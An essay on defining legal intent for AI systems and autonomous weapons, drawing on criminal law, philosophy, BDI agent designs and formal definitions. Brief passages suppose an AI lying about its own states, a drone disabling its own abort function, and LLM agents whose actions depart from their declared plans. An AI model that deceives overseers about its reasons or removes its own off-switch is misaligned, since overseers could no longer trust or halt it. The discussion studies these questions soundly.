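# Can intent be built into machines? Formal definitions, tests, and responsibility for killing by autonomous weapons

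## What the law means by intent

In criminal law, intent is a person's purpose in acting or, under some rules, their certainty that a result will follow. Courts use intent to distinguish more serious killings from less serious ones. A driver who kills a neighbour on purpose has committed murder, one who does so through bad driving has committed a lesser crime, and one whose brakes failed without warning may have committed no crime. Lawyers call the mental element that a crime requires mens rea, Latin for "guilty mind".

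An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The US Department of Defense uses almost the same definition, and a United Nations group of government experts agreed on a similar one in September 2026. The definition covers some older weapons, such as the radar-guided guns that have defended warships against missiles since the 1970s. Most of the legal problems come from weapons that search for people, such as a drone that scans an area with a camera and attacks anyone its software classifies as an enemy soldier.

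Suppose such a drone kills a farmer who was carrying a length of pipe, and a court has to decide who intended his death. A company (the developer) trained the drone's software, the deploying state bought and approved the weapon, a commander decided to use it in that valley that afternoon, and an operator switched it on. None of them picked out the farmer or knew he was there.

A gunman who fires into a crowd, meaning to kill whomever he hits, intends to kill, so it would not matter that nobody knew the farmer's name. In English law, a man who shoots at one person and kills another is also guilty of murder. But that rule transfers a guilty intention from one victim to another, and a commander who means to kill enemy soldiers in wartime ordinarily has no guilty intention to transfer (war crimes have a mental element of their own). So the humans seem unlikely to have had the required intent.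 The drone did select the farmer, but whether it makes sense to attribute the missing intention to its software depends on what intent is, and on whether anyone can define it precisely enough to apply to a machine.

### Intentionality, motive and desire

Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean that a mental state is about something. A belief that it is raining is about the weather and a fear of dogs is about dogs, so both have intentionality, though neither is an intention to do anything. Writers on AI and law sometimes use the word more loosely. *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay's article on legal responsibility for what AI systems do, uses "artificial intentionality" to mean something close to intent.

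Intent is different from motive and desire, and judges have had to warn juries not to confuse them. Lord Bridge gave an example in *R v Moloney* (1985), a murder appeal to the House of Lords, then the highest British court. A man at London airport boards a plane that he knows is going to Manchester. He is trying to escape pursuit, and Manchester is the last place he wants to be, but he still intends to travel there. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, collected further cases from the legal literature for computer scientists. In one, a patient has a tooth out but does not want the pain. In another, a man bribed a mayor to expose corruption, and the court held that he intended to corrupt a public official even though his motive was respectable. This is mildly encouraging for anyone hoping to define intent in a machine, since the definition need not capture desire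 or reluctance.

### The Model Penal Code's four levels

The Model Penal Code contains the clearest written scale of mental states. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published the Code in 1962 as a template for criminal statutes, and many US states have adapted it. The example of a demolition contractor who brings down a building with a man asleep inside can illustrate all four levels of the scale.

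| Level | Test, for a result such as death | The contractor | Offence under the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the result is the person's conscious object | Wants the man dead and has chosen this way to do it | Murder |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that the result is practically certain | Wants only a cleared site, but has seen the man and knows he will die | Murder |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Knows that people sometimes sleep there and does not look | Manslaughter |
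| Negligence | The person should have been aware of such a risk | Never thinks of it, though any competent contractor would | Negligent homicide |

The button, the collapse and the death are the same throughout. If the contractor had searched the building properly and the man had then crept in through a drain, there would be no criminal homicide at all. (The Code also counts a reckless killing as murder where the recklessness shows extreme indifference to human life.)

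Purpose and knowledge differ in whether the contractor acts in order to cause the death. Knowledge and recklessness differ mainly in degree, according to how likely the contractor thinks the death is. Recklessness gives way to negligence when the risk never enters the contractor's mind, and the law then compares the contractor with a reasonable person. A program capable of all four states would therefore need aims, estimates of probability and something that counts as awareness of a risk. Someone would also have to decide whether to judge its negligence against a reasonable person or, as Ashton wonders, a reasonable algorithm.

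### Direct and oblique intent

English law reaches a similar result by using the word "intention" broadly. Direct intent means acting in order to bring about a result, either as an end or as a means. Oblique intent means acting without aiming at a result but knowing that it is practically certain to follow.

The standard example is a man who puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance on it. An article from Expert Witness, a British directory of experts for the courts, traces the example to a 1987 paper by the legal scholar Glanville Williams. The money is the bomber's end and destroying the aircraft is his means, so he directly intends both. The passengers' deaths are side effects, neither end nor means, because he would still collect the money if they all survived. But he knows that they will die, and few people would think him much better than a bomber who wanted them dead. If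 he had insured one passenger's life instead of the aircraft, that passenger's death would be a means, and so directly intended, while the other deaths would still be side effects.

Direct intent does not require the result to be likely. In a problem from Oxford University Press' *Guidance on answering questions in the book*, which accompanies a criminal law textbook, Peter smears peanut oil on his enemy's toothbrush in the hope that she is allergic. She is allergic, and she dies. Peter intended to kill her, even if he thought he was unlikely to succeed.

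Oblique intent does depend on likelihood, so its definition must make clear which probability counts. If the aircraft bomber's detonator works only one time in ten, the probability of deaths given that he plants the bomb is about 0.1, but the probability given that he plants it and it goes off is close to 1. Read literally, the Model Penal Code's test of knowledge uses the lower number, because he must be practically certain that his conduct will cause the result. Ashton prefers a 1993 wording by the Law Commission, the independent body that recommends law reform in England and Wales. That wording covers what the person knows would happen "if he were to succeed in his purpose", so the unreliable detonator is no excuse. Jurors would probably get this right without help, but a program will apply whichever probability its designers specified.

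Ashton adds an exception, from the criminal lawyer J. C. Smith, that nobody obliquely intends a result that it is their purpose to avoid. Suppose a father throws his child from the window of a burning house, knowing that the fall will cause grievous injury and that the fire would kill the child. Under a test of certainty alone, he intends the injury.

### What English juries hear

No statute in England and Wales defines intention for murder, according to the Law Commission's *Call for Evidence Homicide law* (2025). The fault element is an intention to kill or to cause grievous bodily harm. In most cases jurors give "intention" its ordinary meaning, which has been deliberate policy since *Moloney*.

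Moloney was a soldier of 22, home on leave. After a family party, he and his stepfather, whom he loved, stayed up late drinking and began arguing about which of them could load a shotgun faster. Moloney was faster. His stepfather dared him to pull the trigger, and he did, killing him from about six feet away. He told the police that he had not aimed. The trial judge directed the jury that a man intends whatever he foresees will probably happen. When the jurors later asked him to clarify intent, he told them that "you cannot take the top of a man's head off" and see what his intent was, so they had to decide from what Moloney did, what he said and all the circumstances. They convicted him of murder.

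The House of Lords replaced the murder conviction with one for manslaughter. Lord Bridge objected to the treatment of foresight, which he held to be evidence of intention and not a substitute for it, but he did not dispute the remark about heads. He laid down a "golden rule" that judges should avoid elaborating on what intent means and leave it to the jury's good sense, unless the case strictly requires more. Moloney intended to kill if he realised as he fired that the gun was pointing at his stepfather's head, whether or not he loved him, but not if drink had kept the thought out of his mind, though a witness in the room might have seen no difference between the two cases.

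The courts still had to decide how certain a foreseen result has to be. Lord Bridge had suggested asking whether death was a "natural consequence" of the act. Within a year the House of Lords found this misleading, in the case of two striking miners who killed a taxi driver by pushing a concrete block off a bridge. The Court of Appeal then tried the phrase "virtual certainty", which the House of Lords made the settled test in *R v Woollin* (1998).

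Woollin lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son against something hard, fracturing the child's skull and killing him. The prosecution accepted that Woollin had not wanted to kill or seriously injure him. The trial judge told the jurors that they could find an intention to injure if Woollin had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury, and they convicted him of murder. The House of Lords held that this phrase blurred the line between intention and recklessness, and again substituted manslaughter. Under the direction that the Lords approved, jurors may not find the necessary intention unless they are sure that the defendant's act was virtually certain to kill or seriously injure someone, unless something unforeseen intervened, and that he realised this. Lord Steyn accepted that this high threshold might spare a terrorist who gave a warning from a murder conviction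 if his bomb then killed a member of the disposal squad.

The direction sets out when jurors may not find intention, but not when they must. In a later case about a non-swimmer whom attackers threw off a bridge into a wide river, the Court of Appeal held that Woollin had laid down no rule of substantive law, according to a summary from the LCCSA, a London solicitors' association, although Lord Steyn had written that a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result. Jurors who are sure of the virtual certainty may still decline to find intent. The Law Commission reports that the legal scholars Victor Tadros and Andrew Ashworth both complained that nobody has said when jurors should do so. In 2006 the Commission had called this discretion "the price of avoiding complexity". Tadros would rather define intention narrowly and then list the other states of mind that suffice for murder,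 which is more or less what the Model Penal Code does with knowledge. That would suit a programmer much better, because a program cannot apply a rule whose last step is a jury's discretion.

Reform may make the meaning of the undefined word "intent" matter more. *Homicide Offences* (2026), a Law Commission consultation paper, proposes to reserve first-degree murder, with its mandatory life sentence, for those who intended to kill. Those who intended only serious injury would be guilty of second-degree murder. Reckless manslaughter would cover people who were aware of a risk of death or serious injury and unreasonably took it, and gross negligence manslaughter would cover people who culpably failed to notice a risk of death. The consultation closed on 30 September 2026, and the Commission's *Law of homicide* page gives 2028 as the date for the final report.

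Gervais and Nay go some way towards treating legal intent as simply a pattern of words and conduct. They argue that intent in law is a tool for allocating responsibility and has never been a report on inner states. Courts infer it, impute it and, in the case of companies, attribute it to things that have no minds. That may well describe contract law, where an American court once held a man to the sale of his farm although he said he had signed as a joke. It fits murder less well. In *DPP v Smith*, around 1960, the House of Lords held that a driver who killed a policeman clinging to his car must have foreseen whatever a reasonable person would have foreseen. The decision was severely criticised, and Parliament reversed it in 1967. Since then, jurors have had to decide what was actually in the mind of the accused, although they can only infer it from words and conduct.

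Software can be inspected, at least in principle. Ashton points out that an algorithm's estimate of how likely a result is can be a matter of observable fact. But Ashton also notes that some programs learn by trial and error which action to take without ever predicting what it will lead to, so they contain no such estimate.

### Anscombe, Davidson and Bratman

Judges can leave the meaning of intent to a jury's good sense because jurors already have the concept, but an engineer has to define it explicitly. Most attempts at a definition draw on one of three philosophers.

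G. E. M. Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) defines an intentional action as one to which a certain sense of "Why?" applies, the sense that asks for the agent's reason. In her example, a man pumps water from a source that someone has contaminated. He moves his arm up and down to pump the water, pumps it to fill the tank of a house, and fills the tank to poison the people who live there. These are four descriptions of one action, and each after the first answers "Why?" about the one before. The last gives the intention with which he acts. If he says "I didn't know I was doing that" about one of the descriptions, the question doesn't apply under that description, so the same movement can be intentional as pumping and unintentional as poisoning. Anscombe also considers a man who knows about the poison but does not care and only wants his pay. By her criteria he does not poison the household intentionally,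 although a jury given the Woollin direction could find that he intended the deaths. A builder who followed Anscombe would want a machine whose actions are related as means to ends, so that "Why?" has a true answer at each step.

But a person can have a good reason for an act and still do it for a different reason. Suppose a nephew wants to inherit from his uncle, also believes that his uncle is a burglar, and shoots him. Both considerations favour shooting, but he may have acted on only one of them. Donald Davidson argued in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) that the reason he acted on is the one that caused the act. For Davidson, a reason consists of a desire, broadly understood to include any favourable attitude, and a belief that the act will serve it. This suggests building a machine that represents the state of the world separately from its goals, with the two representations together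 causing its actions. An investigator could then change one of them and see whether the action changes.

Davidson himself found a problem with the idea that an act is intentional if a belief and a desire cause it. In his example, a climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and believes that loosening his grip would do it. This thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His belief and desire cause the man to fall, but he does not drop him intentionally. For an act to be intentional, the belief and desire have to cause it "in the right way", and Davidson doubted that anyone could say exactly what that way is.

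Michael Bratman, in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), argued that beliefs and desires are not enough to explain intention. People have limited time to think, so they make decisions in advance and keep to them unless they have a reason to reconsider. An intention is a commitment of this kind, usually part of a larger, incomplete plan. A person who intends something has to work out how to do it (having decided to fly to Boston, one must work out how to reach the airport), rules out options that would conflict with it, and is guided by it when the time comes to act. Bratman tested the idea on two wartime pilots familiar from debates about double effect, the doctrine that foreseen harm can be permissible where intended harm is not. One bombs a school to terrorise the enemy. The other bombs a munitions factory and knows that the children in the school next door will die. Both expect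 the same deaths, but only the terror bomber has to work out how to kill the children, and only he would reject another operation because it might lead the enemy to evacuate them. The other pilot's plan would work just as well if the school were empty. On this account, a machine with intentions needs a way to store its commitments and rules for when to keep or drop them.

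## Intentions as data structures in software agents

The most direct way to give a machine intentions is to write them into its program. Since the 1980s, programmers have built software agents (programs that sense their surroundings and choose their own actions) that store intentions as data a person can list and read. The usual design, the belief-desire-intention (BDI) architecture, takes its three parts from Bratman's theory of planning.

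In *BDI Agents* (1995), Rao and Georgeff explain that a program's beliefs are its information about the world, its desires are objectives it might pursue, some of which may conflict, and its intentions are the courses of action it has settled on. Storing intentions lets the program stick to a decision and reconsider only when something important changes. If it instead recalculated its best action at every step, it might still be calculating when the situation changed. If it ran every plan to the end, it might carry on long after the plan had become useless.

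### One cycle of a delivery robot

Consider a robot that carries parcels around an office building. Its program repeats the same loop for as long as it is switched on.

1. **Update beliefs.** A message arrives about a parcel for Room 312. The robot adds this to its beliefs, which already include its position (ground floor), its battery level (40 per cent) and the state of the lift (working).
2. **Generate options.** It could deliver the parcel or go and recharge.
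3. **Adopt an intention.** A deliberation routine compares the options by rules that the programmer wrote, picks delivery, and adds "deliver parcel to 312" to the list of intentions.
4. **Choose a plan.** The robot has a library of plans, each with a triggering event, a condition that must hold, and a series of steps. The plan for taking the lift requires a working lift, so the robot can select it.
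5. **Act.** The robot carries out the next step and drives to the lift.
6. **Keep or drop the intention.** If the parcel has arrived, or if the robot now believes that delivery is impossible, it deletes the intention. Otherwise it keeps the intention and the loop starts again.

In Rao and Georgeff's practical version, the options are plans, so steps 3 and 4 happen together. A step in a plan can be a smaller goal with its own plan, and the program keeps these in a stack. While the robot presses the lift button, its stack contains: deliver the parcel, reach the third floor, take the lift, press the button. Reading the stack backwards gives the answers to Anscombe's question "Why?", and these answers are in the robot's memory while it acts.

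The design was practical enough for air traffic control. Rao and Georgeff describe OASIS, a system then on trial at Sydney airport, in which up to 70 or 80 agents ran at once to work out the landing order and guide aircraft to their landing times. The agent that set the order kept to it until it believed all the aircraft had landed, or no longer believed the next one could land on time. A change in the wind alone did not make it recalculate the order. Programmers used the same family of software to model air combat.

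### Intention as a persistent goal

In a BDI program, an intention is whatever is on the list of intentions. In *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, Cohen and Levesque (1990) tried to define intention in terms of beliefs and goals, roughly as a goal that the agent will not give up too easily. The formulas below follow the restatement in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, 2007), but use GOAL where that paper uses CHOOSE.

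| Symbol | In words |
|---|---|
| BEL x p | Agent x believes p |
| GOAL x p | p is true in every future that x has chosen to pursue |
| LATER p | p is false now but will be true at some point |
| BEFORE p q | If q ever becomes true, p becomes true first |
| HAPPENS a | Action a happens next |
| DONE x a | x has just done a |
| p?; a | p is true, and then a happens |
| ¬, ∧, ∨, □, ∃ | Not, and, or, always, there is some |

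The first definition is of an achievement goal:

`A-GOAL x p = (GOAL x (LATER p)) ∧ (BEL x ¬p)`

The robot has chosen futures in which the parcel reaches Room 312, and believes that it is not there yet. A persistent goal adds a condition on giving up:

`P-GOAL x p = (A-GOAL x p) ∧ BEFORE ((BEL x p) ∨ (BEL x □¬p)) ¬(GOAL x (LATER p))`

Before the agent drops the goal, it must come to believe either that p is true or that p will never be true. An intention to do an action a is then a persistent goal of a particular kind:

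`INTEND₁ x a = P-GOAL x (DONE x (BEL x (HAPPENS a))?; a)`

The agent has a persistent goal of having done the action a immediately after believing that it was about to do a. The belief condition rules out accidental success. If Davidson's climber had firmly decided to drop his companion, but his grip had slipped before he expected it to, he would not have carried out his intention.

The formula for intending a result p, such as a death, is longer and easier to read in two parts. The first part, READY e, sets out what the agent must believe and accept just before it carries out a series of actions e:

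`READY e = (BEL x ∃e′ (HAPPENS x e′; p?)) ∧ ¬(GOAL x ¬(HAPPENS x e; p?))`

The full definition is then:

`INTEND₂ x p = P-GOAL x ∃e (DONE x (READY e)?; e; p?)`

Here the agent has a persistent goal of having done some series of actions, e, that ended with p true. Just before doing e, it must have believed that it was about to bring p about through some series of actions, e′, and its goals must not have ruled out doing so through e. The definition distinguishes e from e′ because the agent need not know every detail in advance. The robot can intend the parcel to reach Room 312 without knowing which of two lifts will come.

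Foreseen side effects are a difficulty for this definition. Suppose a patient intends to have a tooth filled and believes that fillings always hurt. Cohen and Levesque require the futures an agent chooses to be among those it believes possible, so every future she chooses contains pain, and pain counts as one of her goals. But it need not be a persistent goal. If she learns that the dentist has a perfect anaesthetic, she drops pain as a goal without believing that she has already suffered it or that she never could. She still wants the filling, so she intended the filling and not the pain.

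This only works if her belief about the pain changes at some point. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, pointed out that if she always believes that fillings hurt, the definition cannot separate intending the filling from intending the pain. Software often contains fixed beliefs like this. If a drone's program includes a permanent rule that a certain warhead kills everyone within ten metres, the definition could count the drone as intending to kill a bystander as well as its target. An English jury might also find intent there, because the bystander's death was foreseen as virtually certain, but Cohen and Levesque meant to exclude side effects.

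The computer scientist Munindar Singh found another flaw, which Creel and colleagues explain. To have a persistent goal, an agent must believe that the goal is not yet true. An agent that has just fired a shot therefore cannot have the persistent goal of having just fired one, so if it fires twice in a row, the second shot counts as unintentional. Creel and colleagues fix this by attaching an expected outcome to each intended action, so that a lumberjack intends a deeper cut with each stroke. They accept that some of the side-effect problem remains.

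### Three kinds of commitment

Rao and Georgeff gave intention its own operator, INTEND, rather than trying to reduce it to belief and goals, and wrote rules for how the three attitudes relate. In their logic the future is a branching tree, and each branch is a possible course of events. An agent has one set of trees for what it believes possible, another for its goals and a third for its intentions.

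Every tree in the belief set must have a pruned version in the goal set, but the goal set may also contain trees that match nothing the agent believes possible. The dental patient can therefore have a goal tree in which the filling is painless, however certain she is that it will hurt, and one such tree is enough to stop pain from being her goal. The same holds for her intentions. But the logic only permits her not to intend the pain. It also permits her to intend it, and whoever sets up the model decides which. (Agents in this logic also intend every logical truth, including that it will either rain or not rain. Rao and Georgeff acknowledge the general problem.)

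They then describe three policies for keeping an intention. Below, "optional ◇p" means that p eventually becomes true on at least one branch.

| Commitment | The agent keeps intending p until | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | It believes it has achieved p | BEL(p) |
| Single-minded | It believes it has achieved p, or no longer believes p is possible | BEL(p) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇p) |
| Open-minded | It believes it has achieved p, or no longer has p as a goal | BEL(p) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional ◇p) |

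If the lift breaks and there is no other way up, a blindly committed robot keeps trying and a single-minded one gives up. If the office cancels the delivery, only an open-minded robot turns back. In a drone, the type of commitment could determine whether the attack stops when a commander withdraws the goal. Rao and Georgeff also suggest mixtures, such as an agent that is open-minded about its ends but single-minded about the means.

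### What an investigator could read

The practical benefit is a record of why the agent acted. If someone asks why the robot was on the third floor at 10:42, an engineer can open its log and find the intention, the plan and the beliefs behind them. This is something like the direct inspection of intent that was impossible for the jurors in *Moloney*, who could not look inside the defendant's head.

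If the drone that killed the farmer had been a BDI agent, its log might have contained an intention to attack person 7 and a belief that person 7 was an armed soldier. The software would then have intended to kill the man it killed, but been mistaken about who he was. An investigator would need the log of beliefs as well as intentions, because the intentions alone would leave out oblique intent. For example, if the aircraft bomber had been a BDI agent, the passengers' deaths would have appeared only among its predictions.

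Lagioia and Sartor (2019), in *AI Systems Under Criminal Law*, argue that an agent of this kind could satisfy mens rea, the mental element of a crime. For intentional crimes, they divide this element into cognition and volition. Cognition means awareness of the facts, which they break down into perceiving the surroundings, combining the data into a picture of the situation, and predicting what will happen next. They argue that AI systems can do all three, citing Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, which examined its opponent's likely replies before choosing a move.

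They turn to the BDI architecture for volition. On their account, an agent has an intention when it has used its goals and beliefs to select a plan to carry out. They imagine a bot told to buy a music track at the lowest price it can find in 15 minutes. When the time is up, the bot has a belief that a certain seller is cheapest and an intention to buy from that seller, although no human chose the seller.

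Lagioia and Sartor also compare two medical robots. One gives a drug under the standard protocol, and the patient dies of an allergy the robot had no record of. The other has the allergy on record, predicts the death and gives the drug anyway, perhaps to save the cost of treatment. They think the law may need to treat the second robot differently, even if the law punishes only humans, because the remedy is different. The first robot needs better information or a narrower job, whereas stopping the second from adopting such intentions would be enough.

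In 2014 a group of artists set a bot, the Random Darknet Shopper, to make one random purchase a week from an online black market, with a budget of $100 in Bitcoin. Its purchases included fake designer jeans, a set of fire-brigade master keys and ten ecstasy pills. Swiss prosecutors seized the bot and later dropped the case. The bot did buy drugs, but a program that picks at random doesn't need to represent what it is buying, so its records might contain an intention to buy an item on a list and nothing about drugs.

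Lagioia and Sartor hold that a BDI agent needs more than a criminal intention to be guilty of a crime. It must also be able to respond to reasons, and there must be a criminal law that applies to machines. They would decide whether to have such a law on practical grounds, such as whether it would have any deterrent effect.

### When the record misleads

The programmer chooses the labels in a BDI agent. If someone replaced "deliver parcel" with "poison household" throughout a delivery robot's code, the robot would still deliver parcels, but its log would record intentions to poison households. For Lagioia and Sartor, an internal state is a goal of achieving some result only if the system tends to achieve the result while in that state, and leaves the state once it has done so. By this test, the relabelled robot still has the goal of delivering parcels. Because the test depends on what the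 state does, an investigator must do more than read the log to apply it.

An accurate log can also leave out something important. In OASIS, the aircraft agents' plans included only the most fuel-efficient trajectories. Fuel economy shaped every route they chose, but the agents did not need to form an intention to save fuel, because the programmers had decided this when they wrote the plans. Similarly, if a weapon's library contained no plan for warning or capturing anyone, its log would never show a decision to kill a person instead of warning them.

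Most current AI systems have no such list. A neural network learns millions or billions of numerical settings from data, and nobody writes an intention into it. Lagioia and Sartor accept that inspecting a deep neural network may not reveal its intention, and they consider two substitutes. The system could report on its own states, although it might lie if lying served its objectives. A court could instead presume that the system intended any highly likely result it could foresee. English courts no longer make that presumption about people, and it would be hard to apply to the trial-and-error learners that Ashton describes, which may never predict the results of their actions.

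### Adding language models

Some researchers have tried to restore the explicit list of intentions by building BDI agents around large language models, which are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text. How much the recorded intention controls the action depends on how much of the agent's decision loop they hand over to the model.

In the NatBDI design, according to *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025), the agent stores its beliefs as sentences, and developers write its plans in a restricted form of ordinary language. A language model is used only to judge whether the beliefs imply the condition for using a plan. The rest of the cycle is conventional, so the agent should still run the plan it adopts. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) similarly recommends that the model may suggest beliefs and draft plans, but that explicit rules determine when a suggestion becomes an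 intention (after a person approves it, for example) and when the agent must reconsider.

The model has a much larger role in *From Blueprint to Reality* (2026), which simulates people deciding such things as whether to adopt a new technology. The rule for choosing an action is:

`Act ← BDI(f, B, D, I, S, M)`

B, D and I are the simulated person's belief, desire and intention, and S and M are social circumstances and memories. The function f is a language model that turns all of these into an action. The intention is one of the model's inputs, and the formula doesn't require the action to match it. The program's rules would allow a simulated woman to intend to buy a smartphone and then not buy one. This may be harmless in a simulation, but an investigator could not assume that the recorded intention was the reason for the act.

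An agent's stated plan may not govern its actions, so the connection has to be measured. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) calls the mismatch the "Plan Declaration–Execution Gap" and uses a verifier to check whether an agent's execution follows the structure of its declared plan. Even a perfect match would leave some doubt about whether the plan governed the action, because something else in the model might have produced both.

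A stronger test is to change the statement and see whether the action changes too. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) does this in a grid world, a simple simulated environment made of squares. The researchers alter either the agent's written reasoning or the network's activations (the numbers it computes as it runs), then check whether the agent selects a different action. They use words such as "belief" and "commitment" only to describe measured behaviour and internal representations. The delivery robot would trivially pass such a test, because deleting the delivery from its list of intentions stops the delivery. With a language model, experimenters have to find out whether the stated plan affects the action, and the answer for one model or task may not hold for another.

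## Definitions of intent in terms of causes, beliefs and aims

Most current AI systems have no list of intentions for an investigator to read. Several researchers have therefore tried to define intent in terms of things that many decision-making programs might have: a choice of actions, estimates of what each action would cause, and preferences among the results. If such a definition works, an investigator can use these to establish what a program intended.

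A single example can show where the definitions agree and disagree. An armed drone can strike an ammunition depot or abort, and its software chooses the action that maximizes its expected utility. Destroying the depot adds 10 to its utility and striking subtracts 1, so a successful strike yields 9, while aborting yields 0. The software assigns a probability of 1 to a strike destroying the depot and 0.95 to the blast killing a bystander. The bystander's death would not affect its utility, so the drone strikes.

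Most people would probably agree that the drone intended to destroy the depot, if it intended anything. The bystander's death is a side effect, like the passengers' deaths in the aircraft bomber case, and the definitions differ on whether it counts as intended.

### Ashton's translation of criminal law

Ashton bases definitions of intent on criminal law, partly out of concern that computer scientists who invent their own notion of intent would be imposing it on everyone else. The definitions assume ten things about an agent and its surroundings. Among them, the agent can partly observe and change the state of the world, and there are agreed notions of probability and cause. The agent must also choose its actions, have plans (which may depend on what it finds), prefer at least one state of the world to others, and have a causal model, a representation of how its actions change things.

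A court also needs an accepted model of the world to compare with the agent's own. Otherwise, a program that had learned a model in which its missiles never hurt anybody could be found not to intend harm. A program in the early stages of trial-and-error learning would probably not qualify as intending anything, because it acts at random to find out what happens.

Ashton then lists twelve requirements for a good definition of intent, some of which rule out mere wishes. A football fan does not intend his team to win if nothing he can do would affect the result, and someone who plans to buy a lottery ticket does not intend to win until he has bought it. Intent also depends on what the agent believed when it acted, not on whether it succeeded. Under the Criminal Attempts Act 1981, a person can even be guilty of attempting a crime that the facts made impossible.

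With these requirements in place, an agent directly intends a result of its action if it meets four conditions:

1. Free agency: it could have chosen a different action.
2. Knowledge: it is capable of observing or inferring the result.
3. Foreseeable causality: by its own estimate, the action can cause the result.
4. Aim: either it aims at the result (explicit aim), or it had an alternative that, by its own estimate, was less likely to cause the result (implicit aim).

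Assuming the drone can detect people, it meets the first three conditions for both the destruction of the depot and the death of the bystander. Its only explicit aim is to destroy the depot. But aborting would have reduced the probability of the death from 0.95 to 0, so it meets the condition of implicit aim for the death as well. Under this definition, the drone directly intended to kill the bystander.

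Ashton defends implicit aim as a description of what courts already do. Jurors infer aims from choices, and a man who points a loaded gun at someone's head and fires can hardly deny that he meant harm. That seems right about the gunman, but the clause sets no minimum probability of harm. If the chance of killing the bystander were one in a thousand, the drone would still directly intend his death, because aborting would have been safer. Similarly, anyone who drives to work knowing that driving sometimes kills people would directly intend such a death. Ashton noticed a version of this problem, in which a very safe autonomous vehicle might never leave the garage. The clause also leaves few cases of oblique intent, since it counts almost every avoidable side effect that the agent foresees as directly intended.

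Ashton has since dropped implicit aim and suggested a counterfactual test, under which an agent aims at a result if it would have acted differently had its action been unable to produce that result. The drone would have aborted if its missile could not destroy the depot, but would still have struck if the missile could not hurt people.

### Means, side effects and future crimes

Under a separate clause for means, an agent intends an intermediate result if its actions cause that result and the result is necessary for something else it directly intends. For example, the aircraft bomber intends the explosion because the bomber's actions cause it and it is necessary for the insurance payment.

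The clause for oblique intent requires the agent to intend some other result and to believe that the side effect is almost certain, given either the action alone or the action together with the intended result. The second alternative follows the Law Commission's 1993 wording, so the aircraft bomber obliquely intends the passengers' deaths however unreliable his detonator is. Ashton adds that this holds even if the bomb fails to go off, or is a fake sold to him by the police, as long as he believed it might explode.

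For the drone, both probabilities are 0.95 because the destruction is certain, so the question is whether 0.95 counts as "almost certain". *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) replaces the phrase with a threshold C between 0 and 1. The drone obliquely intends the death if C is 0.9, but only takes a risk if C is 0.99. Neither the paper nor the "virtual certainty" test in *Woollin* sets a value for C. The clause is practical in one respect, because a court can apply it without knowing the drone's preferences in detail, provided the drone intended something.

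Ulterior intent is intent to do something later. An agent has it if it can foresee a situation in which it would act with the intention of causing a result, and has already committed to acting that way if the situation arises. Ashton takes an example from the legal scholar John Child, in which two hunters agree that one will shoot whatever comes out of the bushes. If a person comes out and the hunter cannot tell that it is a person, he kills recklessly. If the plan was to shoot even when he recognised a person, he is guilty of murder and his friend of conspiracy to murder.

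The same reasoning applies to a drone whose software stops changing at launch. If its fixed policy (its rule for choosing an action in each situation) includes deliberately killing civilians in some rare circumstance, it has ulterior intent from the start, even if the circumstance never arises. Ashton notes that, if criminal law applied to machines, such a system might be committing an attempted crime as soon as someone deployed it. But the clause is useful when a drone disables its own abort function before striking. By the time it fires, it has no alternative and so fails the condition of free agency, which could otherwise rule out intent. Ulterior intent applies to the earlier moment when it still had a choice.

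### Guaranteeing the result

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, also use a counterfactual test, but theirs assumes the result will happen whatever the agent does, instead of taking the result away. They assume that the agent always picks the action with the highest expected utility, and infer its aims from that.

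They begin with a causal model, which is a set of variables with equations for how each depends on the others. The depot example needs four variables, each of which is 1 for yes or 0 for no:

| Variable | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| S | The drone strikes | The drone chooses |
| B | The blast would reach the bystander | 1 with probability 0.95 |
| X | The depot is in ruins | X = S |
| D | The bystander is dead | D = S × B |

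The utility is `10X − S`.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding its usual equation. For example, setting X to 1 while S stays at 0 describes a world in which the drone aborts but something else destroys the depot.

Roughly, an agent intends to affect a variable if some other action would be at least as good if the variable were certain to take the value that the agent's action would give it. If the depot were going to be destroyed anyway, aborting would be worth 10 and striking only 9, so the drone intended to affect the depot. If the bystander were going to die anyway in every case where the strike would have killed him, aborting would still be worth 0 and the drone would still strike, so it did not intend to affect whether he lived.

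The test has to consider several variables at once because an agent can have more than one sufficient reason to act. In one of the paper's examples, Louis plants a bomb where his cousin Rufus is having lunch with Sibella, and gains 50 units of utility from each death. If either of them were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill the other. Testing one death at a time would therefore imply that he intended neither.

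Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore look for a minimal set of variables, meaning one that passes the test when all its values are guaranteed whatever the agent does, but contains no smaller set that also passes. The two deaths form a minimal set, so Louis intends both. In the depot example, the destruction and the bystander's death also pass together, but the destruction passes alone, so the death is not part of a minimal set.

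The test's result depends on how much the drone values the death. If it valued the death at −5, striking would be worth 4.25, and the drone would still strike without intending the death. If it valued the death at 3, striking would be worth 11.85, which is more than the 10 it would get by aborting if something else destroyed the depot. The death would then be part of its reason for striking, so it would intend both the death and the depot's destruction. If it valued the death at only 0.5, striking would be worth 9.475, and the drone would abort if something else were going to destroy the depot. It would therefore not intend the death, even though it would welcome it.

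### Outcomes and blame

An agent can intend to affect a variable without intending every outcome that could result. A surgeon who performs a dangerous cancer operation intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend him to die. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add two conditions for intending an outcome. The agent must consider the outcome possible, and the outcome must be the best of the possible values of the variable the agent intends to affect. They accept that "intends" is a strange word when the best value is unlikely, as when someone buys a lottery ticket hoping to win $5 million.

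Their definition covers only direct intent, so it leaves out the side effects that concern criminal lawyers. Ashton applied it to the aircraft bomber and found that, by this definition, the bomber intended to collect the insurance but not to kill the passengers. The paper adds the threshold C for this reason.

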